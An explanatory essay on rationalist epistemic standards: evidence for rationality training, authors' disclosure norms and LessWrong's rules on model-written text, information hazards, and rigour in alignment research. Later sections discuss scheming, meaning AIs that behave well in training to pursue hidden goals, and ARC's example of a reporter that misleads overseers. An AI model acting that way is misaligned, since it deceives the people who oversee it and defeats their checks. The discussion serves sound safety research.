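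By Yudkowsky's standard, the survey used measures suited to an experiment but did not assign participants at random, while the trial did but was too small. Together they make it likely that participants felt better and more effective a year later, but they are weak evidence that the techniques were the reason, rather than the new friends or four days away from home.

### Trials of forecasting and debiasing

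Better evidence comes from outside the community. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran yearly forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, randomly assigned volunteers to receive a training module or no training. The module took less than an hour and taught much of what rationalists teach, including looking up how often similar events have happened, revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence, averaging independent estimates and watching for common biases.

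Chang and colleagues report that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of the four years. A 10% improvement is modest, roughly the difference between being right 80% of the time and 82.5% of the time, with confidence that matches accuracy in both cases. But the training lasted only an hour, and the forecasts were about real events that nobody could fake. Volunteers chose their own questions, so the researchers compared each person only with others who had answered the same ones.

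The study has weaknesses. It counted only people who tried more than 30 questions in a year, so if training made some volunteers give up, the two groups may no longer have been comparable. In the last two years, 83% of the volunteers were men and two-thirds reported some graduate education, so they resembled LessWrong's users more than the general public. Chang and colleagues could not tell which parts of the module worked.

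This trial meets Yudkowsky's experimental standard. The project also passed a reputational test by beating the other university teams in the tournament. A forecasting record is useful as an organisational test because it is hard to fake, but one person has to make a great many forecasts before skill can be distinguished from luck.

Morewedge and colleagues tested training against six biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Each participant either watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The game put players in situations that tempted them into a bias, then gave them feedback on how biased they had been and let them practise. Bias on written problems fell by at least 32% straight after the game and was still down by at least 24% two to three months later. After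 the video, it was down by at least 19% at both points. Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not included. However, every participant received training, so part of the gain could come from having taken the test before. The game also lasted about twice as long as the video, so its advantage may not be due to the feedback.

A follow-up study tested whether the effect would persist when nothing reminded people of the training. About 300 graduate business students decided whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* explains that the story and the payoffs tempt people to race, but anyone who examines the data objectively should see that the engine will almost certainly fail. Some students played a debiasing game before the case and others after it. Those who played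 first were 29% less likely to choose the biased answer, which was to race, and gave fewer arguments for racing. The course timetable determined who played first, so this was not a randomised trial, but the result held after the researchers controlled for grades, test scores and work experience. PsyPost notes that this is a single field experiment that others still need to repeat.

Short training can therefore reduce errors, and some of the effect lasts for months. None of these trials tested the Sequences or a CFAR workshop. The results are most encouraging for calibration games and forecasting practice, which resemble the methods that worked, and least encouraging for reading alone.

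### Alexander's doubts about practical benefits

In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), Scott Alexander agreed that ordinary good sense is very valuable, but doubted that studying rationality formally adds much practical benefit, such as money, status or scientific discovery. He did not count clearer thinking or the satisfaction of understanding things. When another user asked readers to list what they had gained, only a handful replied, and few of the gains were practical. Alexander guessed that the correlation between this kind of training and success was about 0.1.

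He had several reasons. Most people lack the willpower to carry out good decisions, so better decisions alone change little. People who reason wildly about politics often reason quite well about their own business. Many skills are also unconscious, as when a pool player sinks a ball without solving equations. Success also depends on many other things, including height and haircuts.

A correlation of 0.1 means that if half of a group had the training, that half would be about 0.2 standard deviations ahead of the rest. The change in income in CFAR's survey was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.16. Even the top of that range is below 0.2, so a workshop seems to do less for income within a year than Alexander's guess implies. A year may be too short for a workshop to affect pay, though. One commenter on his essay pointed out that people spend years training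 for a job without looking up the pay or their chances of getting it. Avoiding one mistake like that could be worth a great deal, but few people in a small survey would face such a choice in any given year.

The forecasting trial shows that training can improve accuracy. This does not contradict Alexander, who left true beliefs out of his list of benefits. More accurate forecasts lead to success mainly in work that depends on them, and Alexander had allowed a correlation of perhaps 0.2 in fields like finance. The business students' results are closer to a practical benefit, but they too come from a classroom exercise.

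CFAR teaches techniques such as trigger-action plans to address the lack of willpower that he thought was holding people back, and participants reported some of their largest gains in planning and finishing projects. If those gains are real, a good part of his argument fails for this kind of training. But these reports include the answers that Keys trusted least.

Alexander also proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a while and note how often a special technique had probably changed the outcome. He tried this for a few days and found that a technique almost never had. He admitted that the experiment is easy to rig, because someone who is counting will use the techniques more often.

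### How CFAR's leaders judge its work

Anna Salamon, who co-founded and leads CFAR, thinks it made less progress than people might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems. In *Comment reply*, which she labels as guesswork, she blames weak feedback. CFAR kept classes if the staff found them convincing and the students liked them and seemed changed by them. It mattered much less whether the classes helped anyone make progress on an outside problem. Helping with AI safety might have been a test, but results there took too long to appear, whereas she could see at once whether a class made people want to work on AI.

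Salamon's main example is "internal double crux", an exercise in which a person argues both sides of a question until their gut feelings and explicit reasoning agree. She developed it partly from the way mathematicians question a proof they don't yet find obvious. She featured it prominently in workshops on AI risk, largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. One participant, whom she calls Bob, had burnt out while working on AI safety. After the exercise he was no longer worried about the burnout, went back to the work, and burnt out again about a year later. Salamon suspects that the exercise often helped people talk themselves out of correct doubts. Her cases are anecdotes, but she developed the technique and had reason to think well of it.

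CFAR ran about sixty retreats between 2012 and 2020, then largely stopped. It tested new material at a small event in June 2025, and in November it held what it calls its first mainline workshop since 2022. Another followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and CFAR scheduled the next for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. About two-thirds of the content is classic CFAR material, including Inner Simulator and trigger-action plans. The rest is meant to stop people from forcing techniques on themselves against their own judgement. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* lists fees of $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income, and offers a refund to anyone who decides two weeks later that the workshop wasn't worth it. It advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend.

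In *What's going on at CFAR?*, a fundraising post from late 2025, Salamon writes that she used to pay most attention to participants who might work on AI safety or donate. Most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, many of whom valued it because it recruited for MIRI. She says that CFAR no longer recruits for AI safety, that its instructors now work very part-time, and that she would rather close it than return to the old approach. She still thinks the old workshops did many people good, partly through the friendships they made there.

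Some former colleagues are not convinced. In a comment on the announcement, Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook, said he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He believed that some staff did not always put participants' interests first, though he thought that for more than 95% of participants this caused no problem. He gave few details, and another commenter objected that readers could not judge the accusation without them.

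Salamon reports that the November participants were friendly and enjoyed the classes, especially three and a half hours of taking turns to help one another with a problem. She blames this kind of feedback for misleading CFAR before. She acknowledges that randomised trials have not verified most of the material, and the announcement includes a question to readers about what data CFAR should collect.

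### From training individuals to correcting one another

When the team that became Lightcone relaunched LessWrong in late 2017, CFAR was still holding regular workshops. Over the following years the community came to rely less on training individuals and more on mutual criticism. CFAR taught techniques that people could use alone, whereas on a forum strangers can find the mistakes in an argument someone has published.

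Psychology's replication crisis encouraged the change. In the 2010s researchers repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the same results, which cast doubt on some of the psychology in the Sequences and in essays they inspired. Rationalists found that an attentive amateur could often spot a weak study by its small sample or selective reporting. Explaining such a flaw in public helps readers correct their beliefs.

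People are also better at noticing other people's biases than their own. One of the biases in the trials by Morewedge and colleagues was the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less biased than their peers. Someone who is being unfair to a rival may miss it even after long introspection, but a friend can point it out.

Criticism favours true beliefs only if good arguments tend to beat bad ones, but readers may prefer a claim because it is simple or flattering, or because a popular member made it. Median forecasts are accurate partly because forecasters answer separately. People on a forum read one another's comments before they reply, so they can all make the same mistake.

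Nobody has randomly assigned people to LessWrong or a different forum, so the shift lacks the experimental evidence that exists even for an hour of forecasting training. It would be easier to test the forum's reputation by listing its main conclusions from ten years ago, including the unpopular and forgotten ones, and checking how many turned out to be right.

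## What an author is expected to disclose

Readers can correct a post more easily if they know which parts the author checked and which are guesses. Rationalists therefore expect authors to say how confident they are and why. On LessWrong, authors must now also say when a language model wrote the text.

### Epistemic status notes

An epistemic status is a short note, usually at the top of a post, in which the author says how confident they are and what their confidence is based on. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, collects real examples. In one, from a post about information security, the author says they spent a year in a junior role at a large consulting company and worked on five projects, each for a different client. They add that most security experts know much more, and that a handful of other consultants supported their views. These details help readers judge how far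 the author's observations generalize. Suppose the author saw the same bad habit at all five clients. There would be a 5% chance of this even if only 55% of companies had the habit, so the sample can't show that it is nearly universal. One firm's clients may also resemble each other.

Another note on the list reads, in full, "Divine revelation." Readers learn nothing about the evidence from this joke, or from a serious note such as "just some rough thoughts", which would fit almost any post.

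The explainer recommends stating possible biases, qualifications, hours of work and who gave feedback, as well as the real reason for the belief if the post doesn't make it obvious. For example, an author might present six arguments even though a conversation with a professional had already convinced them and they thought of the last four only later. Readers who know this can treat those four as arguments found after the conclusion.

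Authors still write epistemic status notes in their own words, but the notes used to be more uniform. In *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon (2018), proposed that authors choose from a short menu: blank, exploratory, my best guess or authoritative. A user called quanticle replied that the blogger muflax had begun with fixed tags such as "strongly believed", and that the essayist Gwern Branwen had replaced them with a standard list of probability words. By quanticle's account, Scott Alexander then wrote his notes as free text, and others took this as permission to be witty. quanticle wanted fixed categories so that readers could compare posts. Another user compared such categories to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong.

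### Reasoning transparency

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, set out a fuller standard in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017). He wants a document to help its reader answer "How should I update my view in response to this?" He advises authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, say which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

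In one of his own reports, for example, he says that his conclusions about treatments for insomnia rest almost entirely on randomised trials, so a reader who finds a mistake elsewhere in the report knows not to change their mind much. He criticises his earlier report on carbohydrates and obesity for not saying that it also relied most on trials.

Luke Muehlhauser thinks words like "plausible" or "likely" are enough for minor claims, but important ones may deserve a numerical probability. In his insomnia report, he wrote that his list of about 70 research reviews was fairly complete, and added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind. A reader could check this by searching for more.

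Muehlhauser also says what he did not check. He introduced one claim about a method of measuring sleep with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase he says would rarely appear in a scientific paper. He said some estimates of research costs came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he warned readers not to treat its four main assumptions as findings, because he had held them before he began.

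Muehlhauser's extreme example of disclosure is a review by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, of a charity that distributes mosquito nets. It has 125 endnotes, and he thinks that level of detail would take most authors too much time. Some philosophers also object that experts rely partly on trained intuition, and that if they have to justify everything in public, they may use only the reasons that outsiders can follow. Muehlhauser partly allows for this, since he lets authors say that a view rests on many undocumented conversations they cannot summarise. Saying so is honest, but it gives the reader little basis for judging the view except the author's record.

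### Hedging, and whether a note excuses weak work

Readers learn very little from a hedge such as "I could be wrong" if the author attaches it to every claim, true or false. Hedges can also protect an author, who can take credit if the claim turns out right and point to the hedge if it doesn't. A specific disclosure, such as "I read only the abstracts of three of the eight trials", shows readers which claim to doubt and how they could check it, and makes the author easier to criticise.

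A note at the top stating the author's confidence can reduce hedging in the text. Raemon describes a post by the blogger Sarah Constantin that sounded more confident than she was. When readers complained, she said she found it harder to think while wondering whether each sentence would seem modest enough. With a note, she could write plainly and state her confidence separately. A commenter reported the opposite experience, saying he worked out what he believed by choosing words with the right degree of confidence.

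Epistemic status notes also make it easier to publish unfinished work. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel admits to first using them as a trick for sharing half-baked ideas, but defends them as honest and useful. An idea can be worth posting if readers know it is unfinished and can help improve it. The note does not add support for the idea, though, and readers may remember the claim but forget the warning. Psychologists have found that warning people about misinformation reduces its influence without eliminating it. *Epistemic status* therefore advises authors to repeat important doubts in the body of the post.

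Whether a note excuses weak work also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an author saves an hour by not checking a figure, and the error wastes two minutes for each of 1,000 readers, they lose about 33 hours in total. If the unchecked claim accuses someone of fraud, a "low confidence" note will do little to protect that person's reputation.

### What LessWrong requires authors to mark

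In March 2025 LessWrong told authors who used a language model for writing that they must add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they should spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They should also leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Authors could post unedited output in a labelled, collapsed section, as long as the post made sense without it.

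In practice, the style rule nearly banned model-written text, because most of it broke the rule. According to LessWrong, moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. In March 2026 they replaced it with a rule based on where the words came from. Anything that counts as model output must now go in a special block whose header names the model.

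| How the author produced the text | Must it go in a block? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model edited it substantially | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model edited it lightly | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with a model's help | No |
| A person copied whole phrases from a model | Yes |
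| Computer code | No |

Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, put the limit of light editing somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. The policy's own definition of "substantially," "We'll know it when we see it," is less helpful. A model may also suggest moving a section. Authors may ask a model for criticism and make the changes themselves, and the new editor lets a model comment on a draft for this purpose. An author who takes a single useful term from a conversation with a model does not need to put it in a block. Under a later addition, people who are not fluent in English should write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation with no improvements.

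Software scans the text outside the blocks and automatically rejects a post that scores too high for signs of model writing. This check now applies to established users as well as new ones, and the moderators have announced a lower threshold for rejection. Suppose 5% of posts contain unmarked model text, and the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, it would reject 45 correctly and about 10 by mistake. If a lower threshold caught 95% but wrongly flagged 3%, the software would reject two or three more posts correctly and 19 more by mistake. The rule for first-time authors is closer to a complete ban on model text.

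The EA Forum (2026) tried relying on authors' disclosures and found errors in both directions. Some people disclosed that they had not used AI, or had used it only for research, while others who posted low-effort generated text claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum began a trial of automatic labels based on scores from Pangram, an AI-detection program.

### Posts as testimony

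*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the user TsviBT, gives the main reason for LessWrong's rule. Readers can't easily verify most claims, so they rely on the person making them. An author who makes a claim risks some reputation if it is wrong, and readers learn over time whom to trust on which subjects. Readers can also ask what the author meant, which alternatives they considered and what remains unclear, but the author may be unable to answer if a model produced the claim.

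LessWrong gives the example of an author who is asked why they are so confident in a claim and has to reply that they didn't write that sentence and aren't confident. The policy compares this to plagiarism, which takes credit for someone else's work and also misleads readers about what the author believes. Editing by a model can mislead readers in the same way on a smaller scale. If it changes "most of the trials found a benefit" to "the trials found a benefit", the sentence reads more smoothly but makes a stronger claim.

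TsviBT considers the objection that if two texts are identical, it cannot matter how they were produced. Like Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority, this objection holds only for readers who can check everything in the text. Other readers rely partly on the author having checked it.

How much it matters whether a person or a model wrote a post depends on the post. One commenter imagined a post consisting of a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Anyone could easily verify the number, so it would be just as valuable if a model had found it. The commenter also imagined a post of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, collected in interviews, which would be worthless if a model had invented them. The commenter then considered a real post that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had written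 with help from Claude. It included a remark about the time he had spent online as a teenager. Shlegeris published his original draft, which contained the remark word for word.

TsviBT also claims that models lack the kind of thinking that gives human assertions their value, though several commenters disputed this. LessWrong's rule does not depend on who is right, because even if a model has beliefs, they are not the beliefs of the person who posts its text. As one reader noted, a human ghostwriter raises nearly the same issue, but ghostwriters cost too much for the problem to have mattered before.

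### Objections and the moderators' replies

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, dictates his drafts. He gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his writing, asks it to preserve his voice, and edits the result. By his reading, the new policy would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as model output, and many readers would take that label as a sign to skip them. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves.

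A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people, including many respected users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Authors could ask the moderators to check a heavily edited post before publication. Habryka said he had not thought of dictation when writing the policy, and that a dictated text needs no block if the later editing is light. Nanda, whose posts had all scored zero on the detector, was satisfied with this answer but pointed out that the written rule did not include this exception.

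Another user was also dictating a long series of posts and having Claude tidy the transcripts. Two-thirds of the way through, the user saw no loss of quality, but later found the transcripts basically useless and replaced almost every sentence by hand. The user mainly blamed their own dictation, in which they had not explained difficult ideas carefully enough for other readers. This is a single case, but it supports the moderators' doubts about how well authors judge their own drafts.

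Other critics think only quality should matter. One said the restrictions looked like "biochauvinism" and proposed a separate, clearly labelled section for model-written posts. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern suggests requiring people to improve a model's text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample of the model's writing. That rule would keep out careless copying, but readers still could not tell whether the confidence expressed in a sentence was the person's or the model's.

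Habryka replied to an earlier critic that judging quality takes a lot of time. He linked to a dozen obviously model-written submissions from the previous 12 hours. Rejecting such posts took the moderators 5 to 15 minutes a day, but evaluating the ideas in each one would take hours. Good prose used to help readers choose what to read because writing it took effort. Suppose 80% of careful thinkers and 20% of careless ones wrote clearly, so that clear writing had a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of careful thinking. If models let everybody write clearly, the ratio falls to 1.

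The objection is harder to answer when a model has done good research. One user asked why anyone should spend weeks guiding Claude through an alignment project if the write-up would end up alongside careless output. A moderator replied that authors may use models for as much of the research as they like, and that having a human expert verify the result and write it up adds little to the total effort. The moderator also thought the models of early 2026 could not do alignment research without an expert. That argument weakens as models improve, and Habryka expected that LessWrong would have to change its approach substantially within a year or two.

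Some users wanted stricter rules. One would happily ban model-assisted writing altogether, except perhaps for transcription and translation, because making writing easier sometimes makes it worse. This user accepted the blocks as a way to know whom to ignore. A moderator who partly disagreed with the policy worried about its effect on the site's culture. The moderator thought that authors vouch for each sentence they include as worth reading, and that a model can add sentences nobody has vouched for. The moderator wanted the blocks to look like quotations.

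The blocks use a slightly different typeface, and several readers failed to notice where they ended. Habryka made them subtle on purpose because he wanted curious readers to be able to find out who wrote a passage, but feared that authors would avoid a more conspicuous label. Readers who miss the change in typeface can still mistake a model's words for the author's.

Another complaint is that the policy regulates the wording when the facts matter more. LessWrong's moderators had featured a post on solar storms researched with a model's help, and a user later reported that an expert had called its plasma physics mostly wrong. A moderator who had defended the choice then tentatively conceded that the post had more errors than he wanted, though he still thought its central claim was fine. Under the 2026 rule, the post's author would not have to disclose anything after rewriting every sentence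 by hand. One commenter proposed marking any fact that came from a model and that nobody had checked independently. Muehlhauser's "I haven't checked" would mark unchecked facts from any source.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in 2011 as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Instructions for making a virus more contagious are an example. An author who has such information can't follow the usual norm of showing readers everything a conclusion is based on.

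LessWrong's best-known attempt to suppress an idea began in July 2010. A user called Roko described a future superintelligence that would do so much good that it would want to have been built sooner. It might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it, because expecting the punishment would have given them a reason to help. The threat could only influence people who had thought of it, so reading the argument would put the reader in danger. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

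The argument borrows from Newcomb's problem, in which a prediction of someone's choice affects what they receive. But once the superintelligence exists, punishing people cannot make it exist earlier. It might still carry out the threat if people in the past had predicted its choice as accurately as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does, but nobody today can predict a particular superintelligence that well. People who ignore such threats also give it no reason to make them. One can just as easily imagine a machine that punishes those who did help.

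Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He later explained that he had not believed the argument worked, but thought some version of it might, and saw no benefit to readers in spreading it. He was also shocked that someone who thought they had found a dangerous idea would publish it. If the argument is wrong, it does not meet Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information, but it still frightened some readers.

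The ban backfired. Journalists wrote about the forbidden idea, and it probably became better known than anything else on the site. The ban also kept refutations off LessWrong, and people could reasonably infer that the moderators found the argument hard to answer. Anyone who suppresses an idea has this problem, because explaining exactly why it is dangerous can mean repeating it.

In November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results internal unless staff specifically decided to release them. He feared that some results could help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also wanted researchers to follow their ideas without constantly asking whether each was safe to share, and to spend less time writing for outsiders. MIRI continued to publish some of its work on agent foundations.

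Secrecy made MIRI much harder to evaluate. Suppose a productive institute that publishes freely has a 90% chance of releasing an impressive result in a given period, and an unproductive one has a 30% chance. If no such result appears, someone who thought the institute was 50% likely to be productive should lower that estimate to 12.5%. If secrecy reduces the two chances to 20% and 5%, the estimate should fall only to 46%. Donors then have to rely mainly on their opinion of the people involved, and outsiders can't find mistakes in the research. In late 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that it was looking for a new strategy, but this doesn't show that secrecy was the cause or that publishing would have been safe.

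An author who withholds something can reduce the damage by saying so, giving the general reason, and naming someone independent who has seen it. Readers still have to trust that person, but they know which part of the case they cannot check.

Under the part of LessWrong's March 2025 policy that still applies, an AI agent normally needs a human collaborator who vouches for its post. An agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and a considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This exception applies even if somebody would prefer to keep the information secret. An agent that is unsure whether publication would do good or harm should contact a moderator, who may have to learn the secret to answer.

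## What counts as rigour in alignment research

Posts on the Alignment Forum include theorems, philosophical arguments, experiments and forecasts. Readers can check a proof line by line, but they can't do that with a forecast of when AI will replace programmers. An experiment can be statistically sound and still measure the wrong thing. Users of the forums therefore apply different standards to each kind of work, and these standards are clearest in detailed critiques of well-known posts.

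### Theorems about natural abstractions

A mathematical post should define its terms, state its assumptions and prove its claims. It should also separate the theorem from the author's view of what it means, because readers who cannot follow the proof will remember only the interpretation.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, studies abstractions, which are summaries that leave out most of the detail. For example, someone who knows a gear's speed and temperature can predict much of its behaviour without tracking individual atoms. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds, including people and AI systems, learn roughly the same abstractions. If so, people should be able to recognise the concepts inside an advanced AI, which would make alignment easier. Wentworth also proposed that natural abstractions depend on redundant information, which one can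 recover from many separate parts of a system. Someone could work out how fast the gear is turning from any patch of it, but not the motion of a particular atom on the far side.

Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divided the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and checked which of them the mathematics supported. They also wrote full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had published as sketches about 18 months earlier. One of these, the telephone theorem, concerns a chain of variables X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₙ), which measures how much Xₙ reveals about X₀, can never rise along the chain:

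I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A quantity that never rises and cannot fall below zero must converge to a limit. Far along the chain, each step therefore loses almost no information, and a suitable summary of the information Xₙ contains about X₀ also converges. Wentworth interpreted this to mean that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

Suppose a yes or no is passed along a chain of people, each of whom gets it wrong 1% of the time. After ten people the answer is still right 91% of the time, but after 1,000 it is no better than a coin toss. The theorem describes only the limit of an infinitely long chain. The three reviewers thought this mattered because most useful abstractions work at limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy.

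| Claim | Support in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Information about a distant source settles into a stable summary | Full proof |
| If a sparsely connected system has a small summary, most of its variables follow a simple type of distribution | Full proof, apart from some technical conditions |
| The summaries in the telephone theorem depend only on redundant information | Sketch of a proof |
| Redundant information leads to that simple type of distribution | Failed proof (Wentworth thought the claim 80% likely to be wrong) |
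| The summaries are much smaller than the system | No theorem |
| Abstractions form a distinct set and do not blend into each other | No theorem |
| Different minds learn the same abstractions | No theorem |

Wentworth called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet dealt with the summaries' size. The reviewers replied that the claim was entirely about size.

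The reviewers also found two problems that better proofs would not fix. The first is that mutual information does not account for how hard a message is to decode. If an AI stored a scrambled version of every human concept, the mutual information could be at its maximum even if nobody had enough computing power to unscramble them. The second is that redundancy depends on how one describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one reveals which side the other is on. A physicist could just as well describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles, and in the reviewers' example neither of those numbers reveals anything about the other. Wentworth answered that physics favours descriptions in terms of small local regions, which left the reviewers "tentatively skeptical".

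Wentworth accepted most of the criticism and said he had been overexcited about the "basically proven" claim. But he defended publishing sketches, arguing that a formal proof in the wrong setting is wasted effort. The reviewers agreed that such proofs are wasted effort, but pointed out that he had left some details for a mathematician to clean up later and none had done so. He also conceded that limited distances were harder to handle than he had expected when he wrote most of the posts. This supports the reviewers, since it means his sense of which gaps were minor had been unreliable.

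The proved theorems therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI will share human concepts. Wentworth regards that as mainly an experimental question, but he had run only small checks on simple image-recognition networks. Other researchers have found that separately trained networks often develop similar features, but Chan and two colleagues found that small networks could learn different representations of the same task, even with the same design and the same data in the same order. According to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, between one and ten people work on the programme full-time. The entry also lists later results, including work by Wentworth and David Lorell on summaries that stay the same across different ways of describing the world.

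### Counting the ways an AI could scheme

A conceptual argument has no proof to check. Critics instead write out its premises, including the unstated ones, and ask whether the same form of argument leads to a false conclusion elsewhere. In 2023 Joe Carlsmith published a long report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. He put the probability at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems trained by standard methods. One of his main arguments counts the possibilities:

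1. An AI that does well in training without scheming must have fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps with nearly all of them.
3. So most of the possible AIs that do well in training are schemers.
4. Other things equal, training is more likely to produce the more numerous kind.
5. So, other things equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

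The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against step 4 by using it to "prove" that neural networks cannot learn general rules. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. With 19,999 possible answers to each problem, the number of ways to get those 992 right and answer the others in any way is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. If training picked one of these at random, the network would get a new problem right one time in 19,999, but real networks do far better.

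Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad solutions by training some to do badly on new data. These networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly but otherwise did no better than chance. They lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds, so training must favour good solutions over more numerous bad ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but someone who counts only "six" and "not six" would give a six a 50% chance. A defender could reply that goals are the right things to count because they are the basic cause of an AI's behaviour. Belrose and Pope deny this, because they think goals are labels people apply to patterns of behaviour. Many readers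 will reject that view, but they still need some other reason to give all goals equal weight.

The best replies stopped weighting every function equally. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, pointed out that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, explained that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. Suppose a network is a string of 100 bits, and one rule takes 20 bits to specify and another takes 30. The remaining bits can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ strings follow the first rule and 2⁷⁰ follow the second, which makes the simpler rule 1,024 times as common. Ordinary addition is then more common than a table of random answers, and the argument no longer implies that networks can't generalise. It could still favour schemers, because "pursue some goal or other" takes fewer bits to specify than "pursue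 this particular goal".

One reader asked what the counting argument still contributed. The reader pointed out that if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The reader also cited an experiment in which an AI was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this, even though countless stranger rules would have fitted those games too. Byrnes answered that such a simple AI could not scheme, and that an AI capable of scheming would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so the training data would not distinguish between goals.

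The equal-weight version of the argument therefore fails, and nobody has measured which goals real training favours. Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument removes support for its conclusion but is not evidence against it. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to 1. Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But they treat these points very briefly, and Carlsmith objected that they had not covered all the main arguments for scheming. A commenter added that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get ahead, and thought this was reason enough to consider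 scheming possible, though not to call it likely.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, presents the argument that if there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". The quoted condition is the disputed premise, and stating it explicitly lets critics and defenders argue about whether there is such a reason.

### The Alignment Research Center's method

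The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, makes the search for counterexamples part of its research. A "builder" proposes a way to train a safe AI, and a "breaker" describes how the training could go wrong. The breaker's story has to be specific and plausible but does not have to be likely. The builder then revises the proposal, and they repeat the process.

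ARC's best-known use of the method is a 2021 report on getting an AI to reveal what it knows. An imaginary AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. ARC wants to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the AI knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. In simplified form, part of the exchange runs as follows:

1. The builder trains the reporter on cases where people know the answer, and hopes it will be honest in harder ones.
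2. The breaker points out that the reporter might learn to say what a person watching the cameras would believe. This gives the same answers in training. But if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the reporter will say the diamond is safe.
3. The builder penalises complicated reporters, expecting honesty to be simpler than imitating a person.
4. The breaker imagines an AI whose concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person.

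In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 and paid $274,000 for the most promising ideas, but none solved the problem.

Researchers can use this method to reject an idea in an afternoon, whereas an experiment might take months, and they can apply it to AI systems that nobody has built. The standard is deliberately harsh. ARC rejects a proposal if a counterexample shows that it could fail, so ARC may discard training methods that would work on every real system. For instance, if Wentworth's hypothesis is right, the breaker's last story will seldom come true. An unsafe proposal can also survive if the breakers don't think of the way it would fail. One researcher can play both parts, but is likely to overlook the same flaws in each.

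### Negative results on sparse autoencoders

An experimenter should compare a new method with the best simple alternative, on a task that matters, and publish the result whichever way it comes out. Research on sparse autoencoders, tools for finding concepts inside a neural network, shows why the comparison is important.

At each step of processing a text, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary that it learns. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original list accurately with few entries, and hope that each entry will stand for one concept.

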